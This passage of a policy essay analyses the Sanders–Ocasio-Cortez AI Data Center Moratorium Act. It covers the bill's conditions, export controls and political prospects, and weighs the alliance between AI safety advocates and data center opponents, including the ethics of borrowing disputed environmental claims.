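The bill doesn't define "at scale". A 10 MW cluster for training a frontier model could meet the first test, though it would fall below state power thresholds. A 25 MW liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting would meet the second test even if it never ran an AI model.

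Companies could not build or upgrade such sites, and the halt would apply to half-built campuses as well as new ones. Because the definition of a data center includes its server racks, regulators might treat installing newer chips as an upgrade. Companies would then lose one of the main ways to get around a construction halt.

The halt would last until Congress passed laws to ensure that:

- federal officials review and approve AI products before release, to make sure they don't threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
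- workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent job losses
- new data centers don't raise consumers' utility bills
- they don't worsen climate change or harm the environment
- affected communities can approve or reject them
- they receive no subsidies and create union jobs

One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions.

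The safety condition also has a gap, because it requires approval only before a company releases a product. A developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval. Many safety campaigners would want a rule that applied before or during training.

The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. The reports would cover water, energy, emissions, air quality at the site boundary, noise and jobs, among other things. This is much of the disclosure that researchers have sought since 2019. The list doesn't include the computing used for training, so safety inspectors would learn little from the reports about which models a site was producing.

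The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Read literally, the bill would require those countries to have laws on union labor and community consent as well as AI safety. Hardly any country has all of these, so the controls would initially ban nearly all such exports. That could slow foreign developers, but it would give their governments less reason to pass a safety law, because a safety law alone wouldn't restore their supply of chips.

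### How Sanders has presented it

Sanders was the first lawmaker to back the environmental groups' demand of December 2025, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a news report that his office reposted. He has emphasized different reasons on different occasions. When Denver announced a moratorium in February 2026, his office's statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, began with land, water and electricity costs, then turned to job losses and finally to the fear that AI could escape human control.

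A month later, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office described the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). On X the same day, Sanders said the halt would last "until we protect working people" (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). The House announcement kept most of the Senate's wording but replaced "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability" (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

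Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, thinks the order of reasons in the February statement shows what the proposal is really about. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, she calls the bill a "progressive policy grab bag" and thinks general opposition to local construction is behind it. A reader objected that she had relied on an old statement, since the bill itself opens with jobs and extinction. She replied, also in Asterisk, that the bill's operative parts focus just as heavily on labor and resources.

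Both descriptions of the text are accurate. But the February statement responded to a city's decision about land and electricity, so the order of its points is weak evidence of Sanders's priorities. In September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a separate bill aimed at AI models themselves. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Sanders would have had little reason to propose this bill if he talked about extinction only to stop construction.

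### Where the bill stands

Neither chamber has voted on the data center bill. As of the end of August, LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) listed no action on the Senate version after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The House version had nine cosponsors, all Democrats, and went to two committees. Both versions expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

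They would do so in a friendlier Congress, since Democrats won both chambers in November. On November 17, Food & Water Watch hosted a press conference at the Capitol where current and incoming House members urged passage of the bill (Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026)). One speaker was Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which largely controls what reaches the House floor. Frank Pallone has also called for a national moratorium. He is the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce, one of the two committees that received the bill.

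The week before, Josh Hawley of Missouri had become the first Republican senator to call for a moratorium. His office said it should last until Congress guaranteed that data centers would not raise electricity rates, according to a Washington Examiner report on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*. The bill would still need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centers, could veto it. The proposal is now more than a gesture by two progressives, but it is unlikely to become law before 2029.

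### The case for an alliance

The AI safety movement is small compared with the broad opposition to data centers. Understanding AI describes a planning meeting in September 2025 in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents. Hundreds of people came to oppose a data center reportedly meant for Meta. More than a hundred spoke, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m. An organizer said the crowd ranged from goths with nose rings to "grandmas with walkers". The township later adopted a six-month moratorium, and the developer withdrew. The San Francisco protest for an AI pause, held six months after the meeting, drew about 200 people from a metropolitan area of several million.

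A national halt could serve both groups. It would give residents a break from construction and safety advocates bargaining power, because companies would have to accept rules on AI before they could build again. The reader who challenged Purser called the bill, with its export controls, "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". Purser agreed that it would slow AI at least slightly if it could pass.

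Some supporters care less about the delay than about how the bill might change opinion. A second reader of Purser's article defended it as a way to build a coalition. People who worry about water or jobs may listen to a warning about superintelligence from someone who takes their own concern seriously. The reader compared this to the movement for more housing, which unites developers, libertarians, young renters and socialists who otherwise have little in common.

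Some safety advocates more opportunistically suggest adding a sentence about untested frontier models to local data center bans. A county probably couldn't enforce that sentence, but voters would see the idea in a ballot measure they were likely to approve anyway.

### Who would shape the final law

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose this alliance. He calls it a horseshoe coalition because it joins the populist left and right without the center. By his account, such coalitions have rarely passed federal laws, and moderates gain by attacking them. Democratic moderates called the moratorium "idiocy" and "China First" within hours.

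His prediction about Congress looks weaker after the midterms. McGovern and Pallone are senior figures in their party, and several Republicans have moved toward limits. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas supports local moratoria. But it also quotes the economist Matt Hasan, who warns that demanding accountability from data centers is not the same as being willing to halt them nationally.

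Leicht's other argument is stronger. He expects safety advocates to be the weakest partner when lawmakers settle the details, because the groups worried about jobs, bills and the environment have more support from voters. The proposals for ending a halt already differ in ways that support this argument.

| Proposal | What would have to happen first | Does it require safer AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Laws on AI products, workers, bills, the environment and local consent | Yes, before release |
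| Hawley | A guarantee that electricity rates won't rise | No |
| Senator Raphael Warnock, for Georgia | A project doesn't raise bills, pollute or involve secret deals | No |
| Sanders and Casar, for advanced models | Federal safety rules from a new department | Yes, and superintelligence stays banned |

Suppose a halt passes the House by 235 votes to 200 (the numbers here are invented). Of its supporters, 140 care mainly about utility bills and local pollution, 60 about jobs and 35 about safety. The industry then offers strict rules on bills and pollution in return for an end to the halt. The 140 accept and join the 200 opponents, giving the deal 340 votes, so the 35 who care mainly about safety can't stop it.

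Those 35 have much more power before the halt passes, because without them it has 200 votes, 18 short of a majority. Safety advocates should therefore ask for rules on models in the same law that imposes the halt. If Congress only promises to write those rules later, passing them will depend on partners who may already have what they want.

Leicht also thinks the worst outcome would be a second-best pause, in which Congress passed the domestic halt but dropped the export controls, or no treaty followed. Computing and talent would then regroup abroad, beyond the reach of American voters. He thinks export controls alone would eventually fail too, because supply chains can move and other countries can pool the chips they have. He prefers to begin with transparency rules, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, then build a system of independent audits and use the findings to design narrower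 laws.

That plan is easier to pass, but it depends on having time. Leicht believes the current path is going better than anyone could reasonably have hoped. Someone who expects developers to lose control within a few years has much less reason to accept a gradual approach and more reason to risk an imperfect halt. The dispute is therefore partly about the danger itself, though Leicht argues that people who fear catastrophe should also accept his argument.

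### Partisanship and crowding out

Purser warns that a progressive moratorium could make AI safety a "left" issue just when it needs support from both parties. Republicans might then automatically oppose future proposals on models. She also acknowledges that the bill could push Republicans to think more seriously about AI.

So far, partisanship hasn't spread to voters. In a September poll by the left-leaning firm Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams, 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the Sanders–Casar proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, as did 63% of Republicans. Support in a poll can shrink once opponents start advertising, but this result suggests that Sanders hasn't already turned Republican voters against the idea. In Congress, however, Republican support for a halt hasn't yet brought Republican support for the bill's safety rules. Hawley's condition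 for ending a halt concerns electricity rates, even though he has also questioned experts about AI agents that escape control.

Masley, who accepts the case for AI safety but disputes many environmental claims about data centers, worries that voters would see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on the industry than one who wants strict regulation of AI models. A politician who backed a moratorium would get credit for acting on AI, and a later bill on frontier models would seem unnecessary.

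The Sanders–Casar bill is a counterexample, because the moratorium's leading sponsor followed it within six months with a much stricter proposal on models. William Lawrence, a cofounder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, campaigned for the House in Michigan on pausing both, and won. These cases show that the two demands can support each other while both remain proposals. Masley is mainly concerned about what happens after a moratorium passes and public pressure falls, which nobody can test yet at the national level. This concern is most serious for state and local bans, which give a politician the same credit but hardly slow AI.

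Masley makes an exception for a national moratorium with strict export controls, so his disagreement with supporters of the federal bill is narrower than his criticism of the wider campaign suggests. He is also unsure of his conclusions in general, and rates the backlash's effect on safety as neutral to somewhat negative.

### Borrowed reasons

An alliance also raises an ethical question, because safety advocates could gain from public anger over data centers' water use even though many of them think the public greatly exaggerates that use. Whether they can do so honestly depends on what they say.

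Suppose a safety campaigner speaks at a county hearing on a proposed data center. She can honestly say that she opposes it because she fears where AI is heading, and that she is glad to stand beside neighbors who have other reasons. She can also point out that data centers have raised electricity bills in the PJM grid region, which the evidence supports, even if bills aren't why she came. It would be fairer to mention her main reason too, so that listeners can judge her advice. But if she says the site will drain the county's wells when she believes it won't, she is deceiving people to get their votes, even though her motive is good.

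Shared documents are harder because they can include claims that one group disputes. Food & Water Watch's first letter to Congress, for example, gave a figure for AI data centers' cooling water that is far too high. A safety group that signed such a letter would be endorsing a number it thought false, even if it signed only to support the moratorium. It could instead write its own letter or ask for a joint text limited to the demand for a moratorium. Staying silent about an ally's wrong figure is less serious than repeating it, but silence becomes misleading if someone asks the group directly or if the group has built its own campaign on that figure.

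Masley argues that safety advocates should be honest with opponents of data centers, first out of respect. He wants advocates to treat them like intelligent friends who are wrong about one question, telling them so while still inviting them to join. He also thinks a society facing an uncertain danger needs open debate. He imagines someone in the 1930s who foresees nuclear weapons and wins people over with rhetorical tricks. Rival groups would have an equally good excuse to use tricks, and people would be too attached to their side to change course when the facts became clearer.

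His other argument is about lasting trust. Safety advocates ask the public to believe something extraordinary, based on judgments that most people can't check. Listeners may reasonably decide how far to trust them by the claims they *can* check. Suppose careful groups get a figure wrong one time in ten, and careless groups half the time. A listener who starts out 80% confident that a group is careful with facts should be about 44% confident after one wrong figure and about 14% after a second. A wrong figure about water could then lead people to dismiss what the group says about superintelligence.

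Supporters persuaded by a false claim may also leave once they learn the truth, or once a developer solves the supposed problem. If someone backs a halt only because of water use, a developer can win that person over with a cooling system that consumes almost no water.

The usual defense of alliances between environmental and safety campaigners is that coalitions always have mixed motives. A developer and a socialist can both support the housing movement without agreeing on why a city needs apartments. This is a good argument for working together, but it doesn't justify deception, because the developer and the socialist can each state their own reasons and still vote for the same law.

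A more difficult reply is that honesty may not help a campaign win. One of Masley's readers, who admires his approach, doubted that a group gains in public debate by refusing to mislead people. And if the chance of extinction is really 10%, reducing it might seem to justify a few false statements about water. But these statements would usually reduce it very little, because the local bans they help to pass barely delay frontier AI. The temptation to mislead is stronger when the goal is a national halt, but a campaign that needs many votes over several years has more chances to get caught, and the industry has plenty of money to spend on checking its claims.

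Masley says that he knows of no AI safety group that promotes false environmental figures, and that no one senior in the field has asked him to stop correcting them. Safety campaigners may be tempted to use such figures, but so far they mostly haven't. Environmental campaigners can face a similar temptation, and one who considers superintelligence a fantasy shouldn't quote Hinton's estimate of the odds of human extinction to stop a gas plant.

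### What has happened when the groups met

The alliance started badly at the joint march in London in February 2026, in the view of one participant quoted by Understanding AI. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction from AI, called most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and the mood generically left-wing and hostile to big technology companies. He thought groups should be able to ally on shared interests despite deep disagreements, but didn't feel that the other side was cooperating with him. This is one person's account, and the left-leaning marchers may have felt much the same about speeches on superintelligence.

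Some people on the labor left have been uncomfortable too. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about technology and work, told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Many of them see AI as the latest tool for replacing and monitoring workers, and some believe companies exaggerate its progress.

The two camps have also backed rival candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political fund led by the safety advocate Brad Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who wrote an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, ran for Congress against Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff.

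They have found it easier to endorse the same proposals. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed Wiener's bill, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has support from PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute, a technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, the American Federation of Teachers and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. None of these groups has to give up anything to the others to support a shared declaration.

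By autumn, some environmental campaigners were objecting to advanced AI itself as well as to the buildings that house it. *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026), published on Food & Water Watch's website on November 13, described AI development by companies such as Anthropic as a huge threat to the economy, democracy and the planet. The group held a press conference at the Capitol four days later. Lawrence, who also called for a moratorium that day, had already argued for pausing AI models in a video that autumn, saying that even a 5% chance of a bioweapon, an AI-backed dictatorship or a rogue AI hacker was too great a risk.
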